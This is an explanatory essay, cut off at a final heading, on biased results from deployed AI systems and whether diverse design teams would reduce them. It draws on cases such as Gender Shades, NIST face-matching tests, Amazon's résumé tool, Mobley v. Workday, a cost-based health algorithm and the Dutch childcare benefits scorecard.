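# Biased responses from deployed AI systems, and the case for diverse design teams

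## What unequal treatment by an AI system means, and what a diverse team is

Police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to match faces against photographs of suspects. Employers use it to sort job applications, welfare offices and hospitals use it to pick out cases that need a closer look, and members of the public ask chatbots questions. Some of these systems have produced worse results for some groups than for others, such as more false matches for people with darker skin or lower scores for women than for men. A common proposal is to make the teams that design these systems more diverse and inclusive. Its supporters claim this would make unequal results rarer.

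Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2023), in *Challenges and Solutions in AI for All*, reviewed 48 research papers on diversity and inclusion in AI. They argue that the people who develop AI are mostly Western and male, which can unintentionally introduce bias into a design, and that a diverse team can recognise and correct such biases. De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, reached a similar view after interviewing 25 software professionals on four AI projects at a company in Brazil and Portugal. They also note that little empirical work has examined how a team's diversity affects the fairness of the AI it builds. The claim that diverse teams reduce unequal treatment is popular but hard to test as it stands, because "unequal" and "diverse" can each mean several things and many people shape a system before it affects anyone.

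### How people build a system, and where they choose

Suppose a company wants software to sort its job applications. Before there is any data, somebody has to decide that the problem is suited to software and exactly what the software should do. Finding the ten strongest candidates leaves far more room for error than weeding out people who lack a required licence.

Most systems of this kind rest on machine learning. A program works out from past examples how the facts about a person go together with some outcome, and the result, called a model, then makes predictions about new people. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, follow the process from the collection of data to everyday use, and there are choices all along the way. The developers choose which people the data will cover, or else they take over a dataset that someone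 else collected. They choose which facts about each person to include. They also choose the prediction target, meaning the outcome that the model learns to predict, and this is less straightforward than it looks. No company has a column in its files headed "would have been good at the job". The developers therefore use something they can measure, such as the marks that managers gave to earlier recruits. A stand-in of this sort is a proxy. (The word has a second use: a feature that indirectly reveals which group a person belongs to, as a first name often reveals sex, is also a proxy.)

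In training, the developers try several kinds of model and several settings, and keep whichever does best on a measure they chose. They also decide whether one model can serve everybody. Suresh and Guttag give the example of medicine, where the same condition can look different in men and women, so a single model may fit one sex badly. The developers then test the model on examples they held back from training. If few of those examples concern older applicants, the model can do poorly with older applicants and still get an excellent overall score.

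A model often produces a score, and someone must set the threshold above which the system reports a match, a risk or a recommendation. A deployed system is one in real use on or by the public, as opposed to a model that researchers have only tried out in a study. Once a system is deployed, its effects also depend on the staff who use it. For example, a recruiter may read every application with its score beside it, or may read only the twenty with the highest scores. The language models behind chatbots also involve raters, people who label training data or judge the model's answers so that the model can learn from their judgements.

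The remedy for an unequal result depends on which of these steps produced it. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with a hypothetical example of two engineers. One is building a smile detector and finds that it misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. Her colleague is building a system that predicts which job candidates are suitable, using ratings that people gave to past candidates, and it seldom recommends women. He copies her remedy and adds many more women to his data, but nothing changes. Her data had too few women, whereas his ratings were a poor proxy for ability, and the ratings he added had the same fault.

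### What counts as bias, and what counts as discrimination

A biased response is an output that is systematically less accurate or less favourable for one group than for another without good reason. The word "systematically" excludes isolated errors. People disagree about what counts as a good reason. A medical system may be right to take a patient's sex into account, since sex can affect what a symptom means. People may also object to a system whose output is accurate. Women made up 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so an image search for "CEO" that returned one woman in every twenty pictures would have matched that proportion. Whether it should match is a question about values that more data will not answer. Suresh and Guttag note that Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women.

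Discrimination is a narrower, legal idea with two forms. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine protected characteristics: sex, race, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage or civil partnership. Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone less favourably because of one of these. A screening tool that deducted points from women because of their sex would be a clear example.

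Indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact, occurs when an employer applies a seemingly neutral rule to everybody, the rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the employer cannot show that it is, in the Act's words, "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". For example, a tool that rejects anyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history doesn't mention sex, but it will tend to disadvantage women, because more women than men stop work to look after children. The employer might have a defence if recent experience really mattered for the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), reduces the American version to whether a screening device measures what the job requires.

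Developers sometimes delete sex and race from their data. This removes the crudest kind of direct discrimination, but the system can still discriminate through features that serve as proxies for the deleted ones, such as a gap in work history. The case for diverse teams is mostly about this second kind of harm, which well-meaning developers could cause without noticing.

### Two ways of measuring the difference

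The simplest measure compares how often a system picks people from each group:

selection rate = people selected from the group ÷ people from the group who applied

| | Applied | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Women | 100 | 28 | 0.28 |

The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.28 ÷ 0.40, or 0.70. US employee selection guidelines from 1978 provide a rule of thumb for such ratios. In the text that the EEOC (2024) applied, enforcement agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths (0.80) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's rate in the example is below that threshold, and 32 women would have had to get through to meet it.

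The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A ratio under 0.80 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. That exception applies to this example. If the tool treated men and women alike, a standard test puts the chance of a gap at least this wide at about 7 in 100, which misses the conventional cut-off of 5 in 100. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, chance could be all but ruled out. In the other direction, a tool that selected 400 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women would pass the rule with a ratio of 0.875, but the difference would be statistically significant. If the difference also matters in practice, the agencies may still treat it as adverse impact.

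The rule is losing its official backing. In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards racial discrimination, and in December SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reported that the EEOC had approved a final rule withdrawing the selection guidelines. Withdrawing them does not change the rule's arithmetic or end the ban on unjustified disparate impact, which Congress wrote into statute, as the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out.

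Selection rates have a blind spot: they take no account of whether the system was right about anybody. For that one needs an error rate, and the most useful here is the false positive rate:

false positive rate = people wrongly flagged ÷ all people who should not be flagged

Take a system that flags welfare claims for investigation, so that "selection" is now something to avoid. The numbers are invented.

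| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 100 | 100 |
| Claims that really are faulty | 40 | 20 |
| Faulty claims flagged | 24 | 12 |
| Sound claims flagged | 6 of 60 | 18 of 80 |
| Selection rate | 30 ÷ 100 = 0.30 | 30 ÷ 100 = 0.30 |
| False positive rate | 6 ÷ 60 = 0.10 | 18 ÷ 80 = 0.225 |

The system has the same selection rate for both groups and catches 60% of the faulty claims in each. But among people who have done nothing wrong, those in group B are more than twice as likely to be investigated as those in group A.

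Suppose the developers lower group B's false positive rate to 0.10 while still catching 12 of its 20 faulty claims. The system now flags 12 faulty and 8 sound claims in group B, 20 in all, against 30 in group A, so the selection rates are no longer equal. If one group really has a larger share of faulty claims, a system with the same error rates for both groups must flag them at different rates, unless it does no better than chance. Choosing which measure to equalize is therefore another decision someone has to make, and two fair-minded teams could choose differently.

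Measuring the false positive rate also requires a reliable record of which claims are faulty. If investigators checked group B's claims more closely for years, the files will contain more faults for that group, and some mistaken flags will be recorded as correct.

### What makes a team diverse

Demographic diversity is variety in the sex, ethnicity, age, disability, sexual orientation and similar characteristics of a team's members. A team can vary widely in one characteristic and hardly at all in another. De Souza Santos and colleagues describe their 25 interviewees as considerably diverse, and in some respects they were: eight were women, one was non-binary, six were LGBTQIA+ and four were neurodivergent. But 20 were White and only one was Black. One of the four projects was a facial recognition system for a cosmetics company, where the first concern would be skin colour.

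Cognitive diversity is variety in how people reason, what they know and which errors they make. Some researchers define it more narrowly and call differences in training and experience informational diversity. Cognitive and demographic diversity do not always occur together. Five engineers of five nationalities who took the same degree in the same department may approach a problem in nearly the same way. Two White men, one a statistician and the other someone who has worked in a benefits office for twenty years, may disagree even about what the problem is. People who argue for diverse teams usually assume that different lives teach people different things, so a demographically diverse team will also be cognitively diverse. This is plausible for some kinds of knowledge and much less plausible for others.

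Neither kind of variety has any effect if the people concerned have no say. Inclusion is the degree to which team members can speak up and affect decisions. Participation means involving people outside the team in the design of a system that will affect them. The literature often treats the two as one. Shams and colleagues, for instance, adopt a definition of inclusion that covers both the people who shape AI and the people it affects. But a junior programmer whose objections are ignored and a welfare claimant whom nobody consulted have different complaints, and a company could address one without addressing the other.

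### Where the claim can fail

Some good reasons to want diverse teams, most obviously fair access to well-paid jobs, have nothing to do with bias in the product. The claim at issue here is the causal one that a more diverse team would have prevented the unequal result. This is true in a given case only if a choice by the team caused the result, a more diverse team would have chosen differently, and its choice would have prevailed. If each condition had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all three would hold about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

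The cause may lie outside the design team. For example, developers might supply a face-matching system with a cautious threshold, only for the police force that bought it to lower the setting or an officer to treat a possible match as proof. A different development team would not have helped the person arrested. A bad prediction target, by contrast, is usually somebody's decision, and one can at least ask who made it.

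It is harder to establish whether other people would have decided differently. Suresh and Guttag's second engineer noticed that his system was marking women down and tried to fix it, but he misread the cause. A woman in his place might have suspected the ratings sooner, particularly if managers had underrated her in the past. So might a man who had worked in personnel, and possibly neither would have. A real example looks more promising. One of the professionals whom de Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed recalled that having a deaf team member had led the team to rethink how people would interact with its product, a question on which a deaf colleague has relevant knowledge. Still, nobody could observe what the same team would have done without that colleague, and a different team can also introduce mistakes that the original one would have avoided.

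The better choice then has to make it into the released system. A tester may find that a system fails one group and report it a month before launch to a manager who has a contract to fulfil and no budget for new data. That team was diverse enough to see the problem but lacked the authority to delay the launch.

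## Training data that leave people out or record past discrimination

A tester can report that a system fails one group only if the failure is visible, and training data can hide failures in two ways. The first is under-representation, where a dataset contains few people from a group, so the model has little to learn from and makes more mistakes about them. The second is biased records, where a dataset has ample data on every group, but the recorded outcomes are decisions by people who favoured one group over another, and the model learns to decide as they did.

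As Suresh and Guttag's two engineers illustrate, collecting more examples can cure under-representation but not biased records.

### Too few examples of a group

Training usually adjusts a model to minimise its average error over all the examples, and a small group has little effect on that average. Suppose that 95% of the faces in a dataset belong to group A and 5% to group B, and that a model mislabels 4% of A and 30% of B. Its average error is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 30% = 5.3%. Halving group B's error to 15% would lower the average to 4.55%, but cutting group A's error from 4% to 3% would lower it further, to 4.35%. Training will therefore favour a one-point gain for group A over a fifteen-point gain for group B.

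A small number of examples from group B also captures too little of the variety within that group. Having few examples may not do harm if the same features give the right answer in both groups, because a model can then learn them from group A and apply them to group B.

The best-known measurements of such a gap date from 2017. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a photographed face as male or female. (People often cite the study as a test of face recognition, where software decides whether two photographs show the same person. That is a different task.)

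Buolamwini and Gebru first examined the photo collections that researchers were using to test facial analysis software. The US government had set out to make one of these, IJB-A, geographically diverse, but nearly 80% of its 500 people had lighter skin, and only 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. So Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each face on a six-point scale of skin type, and the researchers counted the three lightest grades as lighter and the rest as darker. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product mislabelled.

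| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

IBM's product misclassified the gender of more than one in three darker-skinned women and about one in 300 lighter-skinned men. The older test collections would have hidden much of this gap. With the same error rates by skin type and gender, IBM's overall error on IJB-A's mix of people would have been about 5%.

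Poor photographs could have produced the same pattern, since the pictures from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were consistent and who included people with lighter and darker skin. In this group, Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women and no one else.

The companies had not disclosed their training data, so under-representation was only the most likely cause. A follow-up audit made it more likely. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini reported repeating the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Microsoft said that it had expanded and revised its training data, but it had also improved the classifier,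 so the whole gain can't be credited to the data. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies whose failures had not been published in the original audit, and found higher error rates. Amazon's product mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's mislabelled 22.5%.

Anyone on those teams could easily have seen the problem if they had looked. One of the two researchers graded the skin type of everyone in IJB-A and a second collection, nearly 2,700 people in all, without help. The companies lacked a reason to do this tedious job, and here the argument for diverse teams has some force. Buolamwini, who is Black, became interested in the subject when face-tracking software failed to detect her own face. But the results for Face++, a Chinese product, suggest a limit to the argument. The study included it because earlier research had found that Western and Asian face recognition systems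 each tended to do better on their own populations. Its error rate for darker-skinned women, who were probably missing from its team as well, was almost the same as IBM's.

### Face recognition in the latest government tests

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing test of face-matching software. One part covers searches, in which the software compares a single photograph with a large gallery and reports anyone whose similarity score is above a threshold. A false positive occurs when the software matches a person who is not in the gallery to someone who is. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, describes a gallery of 727,975 border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 people. NIST searches it with 858,098 better-quality photographs from application offices. It has no records of ethnicity,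 so it uses region of birth and reports results for men and women from Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia. It applies the same threshold to everyone, as most real systems do.

The gap in false positive rates between groups varies widely by algorithm. In one of NIST's examples, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times that of Eastern European women. In a third, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

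Part of this comes from the gallery, because a person is more likely to be falsely matched when it contains more people who look like them. It held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. If false matches rise in proportion to those numbers, which is only roughly true, the gallery accounts for a factor of about 3.4 and leaves a factor of about 60. The same correction raises the figure for West African women, who were the smallest group, with 10,675 people. Their figure of 19 would be nearer 50 if the gallery held as many of them as Eastern European women. NIST warns against applying its figures to other galleries, and a police force or a shop would get different ones.

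NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists under-representation in the training images as one possible cause of such gaps. It can raise similarity scores across a whole group, making the software more likely to match two different people in that group, even when the photographs are excellent. The opposite error, failing to match two pictures of the same person, depends heavily on the photography. A camera that under-exposes dark skin will cause more of these failures, however many dark-skinned people are in the training data.

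The large gaps are avoidable. In NIST's 2019 tests of searches, the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate, so developers did not have to sacrifice accuracy for equity. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between groups. But buyers do not always have a top-ranked or recent algorithm. A NIST presentation covering accuracy gains up to 2026 lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk. This risk matters most where police search for suspects.

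A company that submits an algorithm to these tests gets separate error rates for all eight groups, so developers can now see the problem regardless of who works there. Someone at the company still has to read the results and care about the group with the highest error rates.

### Speech recognition

Transcription software has had a similar problem with voices. Researchers measure its accuracy by the word error rate:

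word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

*Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke, Nam, Lake and colleagues, 2020) compares how accurately systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft transcribed interviews with 73 Black and 42 White Americans. The recordings were matched on the speakers' age and sex. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for White speakers. Black men had the highest rate, at 0.41, and White women the lowest, at 0.17. Every system had a higher error rate for Black speakers. Microsoft's rates were the lowest (0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for White speakers) and Apple's were the highest (0.45 and 0.23), so even the best system had a higher error rate for Black speakers than the worst had for White speakers.

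A transcription system of that period had one part that turned sound into candidate words and another that estimated which word sequences were likely. To find out which part was at fault, the researchers compared Black and White speakers saying identical phrases. The gap was just as large, which suggested that the part that handles sound was at fault. They thought the likely reason was that the training data had too few recordings of African American speech.

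A Black engineer might have noticed the errors by talking to the product for five minutes. But errors rose with the number of features of African American Vernacular English in a person's speech, and Black speakers from Rochester, New York, who used fewer of these features, had error rates close to those of White speakers. An engineer who talked like the Rochester speakers could have tested the product and found nothing wrong. The team needed someone who knew the dialect, and counting its members by race would not show whether it had one. The training data might not have revealed the problem either, because collections of recordings often lack information about who is speaking.

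In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi, Mei and colleagues (2024) found a different kind of failure in a newer system, OpenAI's Whisper. In about 1% of the recordings they tested, it added whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these additions were harmful, for example because they introduced violence. A system can make such errors and still have an excellent average word error rate. The additions were more common for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They tend to pause for longer, and long silences seem to trigger the additions. Google's service produced nothing comparable from the same recordings, so the design of the model probably matters as well as the data.

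### Records of biased decisions

Biased records are harder to detect than missing data, because a model that repeats the bias scores well on the usual tests. For example, a company might have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, with 400 in each group able to do the job well. If its managers hired 300 of the capable men but only 200 of the capable women, a model trained on those decisions would learn that 30% of men and 20% of women were good enough.

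The developers then test the model on past decisions by the same managers that they held back from training. A model that marks women down will match those decisions more often than a fair model would, so it will score better. Breaking the results down by sex exposed the failures in face classification, but it may not reveal this bias, because the model could predict the managers' decisions equally well for men and women.

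A comparison of selection rates would show a difference, since 0.20 ÷ 0.30 is 0.67, but not its cause. The files would look the same if the managers had judged everyone correctly and only 200 of the women had been capable. To tell these possibilities apart, somebody has to know something that is not in the files, such as how the managers made their decisions or how the rejected women did elsewhere. This gives people with varied experience a clearer role than they have in detecting under-representation, where counting is enough. If they suspect bias, the team would still need evidence to act on.

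### Amazon's résumé tool

The standard example is a recruiting project that Amazon began in 2014 and had given up by early 2017. Dastin (2018) described it in Reuters' *Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool That Showed Bias Against Women*, drawing on five people familiar with the project. An Edinburgh team that grew to about a dozen people built some 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models learned patterns from résumés submitted to the company over ten years, mostly by men, and gave applicants one to five stars. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

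Biased hiring decisions may explain this result, as people usually assume, but Dastin's account does not specify exactly which outcome the models learned to predict. If they scored applicants by their resemblance to earlier successful ones, the shortage of women would have counted against women even if every manager had been fair. The two faults would then overlap, because the lack of women in the data would have led to more women being rejected.

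Accounts differ on how much Amazon used the tool. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates", but did not deny that they had looked at the recommendations. These statements could both be true, depending on what "evaluate" means. Nobody has shown that any particular woman missed out on a job because of the tool. The tool also seems to have worked poorly in general, since it often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs and its results were close to random. Bias was only one of Amazon's reasons for abandoning it.

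Amazon's team could have foreseen the problem, since anyone who knew the technology industry could have guessed that ten years of applications came mostly from men. Searching the results for women's colleges would have confirmed the effect. People at Amazon did notice it within about a year. The engineers made the models neutral towards the terms they had found, but they could not guarantee that other terms would not produce the same bias. A team with more women might have raised the objection in 2014 and saved the company some money, but it would have had the same difficulty correcting the data.

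### Why deleting sex or race does not help

The models that penalised the word "women's" did not need a column for sex, because résumé features that are each a little more common among women than among men can together indicate sex. Suppose a hobby is twice as common on women's résumés. In a pool with equal numbers of men and women, an applicant who lists it has a two-in-three chance of being a woman. If an applicant has three such features, and they are independent of one another within each sex, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or an 89% chance. A model can put women at a disadvantage by learning that these features went with rejection in the past, without ever inferring anyone's sex.

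Deleting sex from the data may not stop a model from carrying on the managers' preference, because other details can correlate with sex. A model given only typing speed and a test score could not carry on the preference if neither was related to sex. But real applications contain names, schools, job titles, dates and hobbies, which can indicate an applicant's sex. Researchers rely on this when they test language models with résumés that differ only in the name. Developers can delete more of these details, but many of them also help show whether a person can do the job. Dates of employment, for example, reveal both career breaks and recent experience.

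Deleting attributes such as sex and age from the data also prevents developers from checking the results for bias. To compare selection rates, someone must know which applicants are women or over 40. A more careful approach is to withhold that information from the model but give it to the people who test it. Testing only measures the bias. To correct it, developers need to replace the biased decisions in the training data with a better record of who can do the job, if one exists.

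### Mobley v. Workday

The largest current dispute about hiring software concerns these questions, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, a Californian company that makes personnel software, in February 2023. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies using Workday's AI hiring tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. Three more named plaintiffs have joined him, and together they claim that the tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people.

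The plaintiffs blame biased records. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), they claim that the tools rely on biased data or imitate and worsen past discrimination in hiring. They also point to proxies for protected traits. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and another plaintiff's claim concerns signs of illness such as medical leave.

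The tools work inside the software that employers use to receive applications. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, describes one of them, Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in a job advertisement with those in a résumé and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Such a comparison need not use past hiring decisions, so the plaintiffs will have to prove the factual claim about training data. Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters, are also at issue.

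An applicant who meets a prejudiced manager at one company can try another, but if both companies screen applicants with the same faulty model, the second application meets the same obstacle. The plaintiffs say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024. Workday answers in its court filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), that there is no single model to blame. It says that two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on.

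Judge Rita Lin has so far ruled on which claims may go ahead. In July 2024 she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the claim of disparate impact. She accepted that Workday could plausibly be an agent of the employers, because its tools allegedly rejected and recommended candidates. She explained that a spreadsheet's maker, by contrast, would not be responsible if an employer used the spreadsheet to filter applicants. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. The bar for this step is low (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025).

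On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss claims under California's anti-discrimination law. Workday had argued that the law did not cover people outside California who applied for jobs elsewhere. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the law's reach depended on where Workday acted, and the plaintiffs say it designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. If the plaintiffs are right, Workday could be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are. Lin also let the claim about proxies for disability continue, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

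Workday called the claims false. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), it said that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", and that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. The first point is a good answer to the charge of intentional discrimination, which Lin had already dismissed, but a weak one to disparate impact, because a college or an employment gap can be treated as a job qualification and still act as a proxy for a protected trait. The testing would be much more convincing if outsiders could see it.

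Lin refused Workday an early appeal on the age claim in July, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify the case as a class action, and on 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that applicants reported the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because by the plaintiffs' figures employers made about one offer for every 13 applications in 2024, so most applicants should expect rejection or silence with or without the AI. The run of rejections that Mobley alleges is harder to explain this way. If every application had a one-in-13 chance, 100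 in a row would fail only about once in 3,000 times. But some applicants and some jobs have much lower chances than the average, so the run alone does not show that the AI was responsible. It would be useful to compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants, but Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained do not contain it. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

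It is not known whether anyone at Workday could have seen a problem, because the court ruled in May 2026 that the company's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match are legally privileged, and the results remain private. In July the court found that applicants' data sit in separate customer accounts that Workday may not freely access. An engineer there of any background might therefore have suspected a problem but had no data to check. Each employer can examine its own applicants, but a company that gets 30 applications a year from people over 50 can't tell whether their rejections result from a faulty model or from chance.

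## Prediction targets and risk factors that disadvantage a group

The systems described so far learned from data that left people out or recorded unfair decisions about them. A system can also disadvantage a group when its data are complete and accurate. Its developers may have set it to predict the wrong thing or let it score people on a feature that should not count against them.

### A health programme that selected patients by cost

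Suppose a hospital has a program that offers extra nursing and quicker appointments to its most seriously ill patients. Its records don't directly measure how ill patients are, so it buys a model that predicts what each patient will cost next year, and it enrolls everyone whose predicted cost is above $8,000. Two patients are equally ill. One has generous insurance, lives near a clinic and will cost $10,000. The other gets less care because he can't easily take time off work to see a doctor, and he will cost $7,000. The model predicts both costs exactly, and the hospital enrolls only the first patient.

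If costs rise in proportion to illness, the second patient, who has poor access to care, would have to become 14% more ill to reach the $8,000 cut-off, whereas the first could be 20% less ill and still reach it. At the cut-off, both would have the same score, but the second patient would be 43% more ill than the first. More data or a more accurate model would not help, because the predictions are already perfect.

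Researchers call this label bias. A label is the recorded value of the prediction target in the training data, here the patient's bill. It is biased if it understates the quantity that matters by more for one group than for another. The ratings that misled Suresh and Guttag's second engineer were also biased labels, but because they were opinions, their bias was easier to suspect than bias in a factual record such as a bill.

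Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this fault in a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for such programmes. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider others in the upper part of the range.

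The model did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so a developer who compared its predictions with the actual bills in each group would have found nothing wrong. The researchers instead compared the patients' health. At the score where the hospital put people forward automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less because unequal access to care reduced spending on their treatment.

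*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* measures the effect on selection by replacing the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with the sickest Black patients below it, until the next pair to be swapped are equally ill. This would raise the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is an ideal that no model had reached, though people often quote it as the result of correcting the target. When the researchers trained their own models, changing the target from cost to the number of active chronic conditions raised the Black share of the top 3% from 14.1% to 26.7%, without adding any patients to the data.

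*Dissecting racial bias* studied one model at one hospital, a limit that *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses. But the model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same pattern. It then worked with the researchers to test a prediction target that combined health with cost. With that target, the excess illness among Black patients, compared with others who had the same score, was 84% lower.

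The manufacturer had chosen to predict cost, and the hospital had chosen to treat predicted cost as a measure of need. Both choices had some basis, because insurers record every bill, bills rise with illness, and hospitals run these programmes partly to save money. If saving money were the only aim, cost would be the right target. Much of the industry had made the same choice.

The harm was still foreseeable. American researchers had documented for decades that Black patients get less care, which implies that their bills will be smaller. *AI health literacy* suggests that the data scientists may not have realised how far unequal access would affect a cost-based target, that compliance staff may not have known how to audit it, and that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect too little treatment. This is conjecture, but it fits the facts. All of them needed to know something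 about health care that was not in the data. A Black doctor or a White health economist would probably have known it, but a Black software engineer might not have.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands can claim benefits for part of their childcare costs. Toeslagen, the tax administration's benefits office, pays in advance and checks claims afterwards, which spares parents a long wait but leaves the system open to abuse. From 2011, political pressure led the office to focus on fraud, and its focus increased after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names.

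In April 2013 the office began using a model to score new applications and changes to existing ones. The fullest account of how it worked is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. This produced a scorecard with points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and its nursery. The more an application resembled the incorrect ones, the closer its total came to 1, the highest possible risk. According to the authority, the 100 highest-scoring applications each month went to staff to check by hand.

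One of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The office took nationality from the population register and reduced it to yes or no. A Belgian and a Ghanaian therefore both counted as not Dutch, while someone with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality counted as Dutch. Not having Dutch nationality raised the risk score. The tax administration said it had used the indicator since 2013, and the authority could document its use from March 2016 to October 2018.

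Officials stressed that nationality alone could never get an application selected. This is a weak defence, because the same is probably true of every indicator on a scorecard with dozens of them, and a single indicator can still decide who is checked. Suppose the other indicators give two families a risk score of 0.78, foreign nationality adds 0.03, and staff check every application above 0.80. They will check only the foreign family, because of its nationality. Nationality did not always decide the outcome, though. The junior finance minister (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022) told parliament that the people selected differed from other claimants on many indicators at once, so most would probably still have been in the highest risk group if they had scored differently on one.

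The authority found the indicator both unlawful and discriminatory. Foreigners need the right kind of residence status to receive the benefit, so the office had a legitimate reason to check it. But the scorecard had no indicator for legal residence, only one for nationality, which counted against a German nurse who was entitled to the benefit. The authority concluded that the office could have used less intrusive information and that the distinction was disproportionate to its purpose. It called this discrimination by nationality, not racial discrimination or ethnic profiling.

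Nationality may well have helped to predict errors for a time. The office said that it removed the indicator in 2018 because retraining had shown that nationality no longer did so. This statistical reason implies that the office would have kept the indicator if it had still helped to predict errors, even though the legal objection would have applied in that case too.

After this, the office still scored people on a second indicator, the age of their citizen service number, which Dutch residents get at birth or after they arrive. The office itself described the indicator as showing how long someone had been in the country. It was a proxy for nationality, and the junior minister drew parliament's attention to it only in April 2022, almost two years after the office had shut the model down.

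### What the model did to families, and what people did

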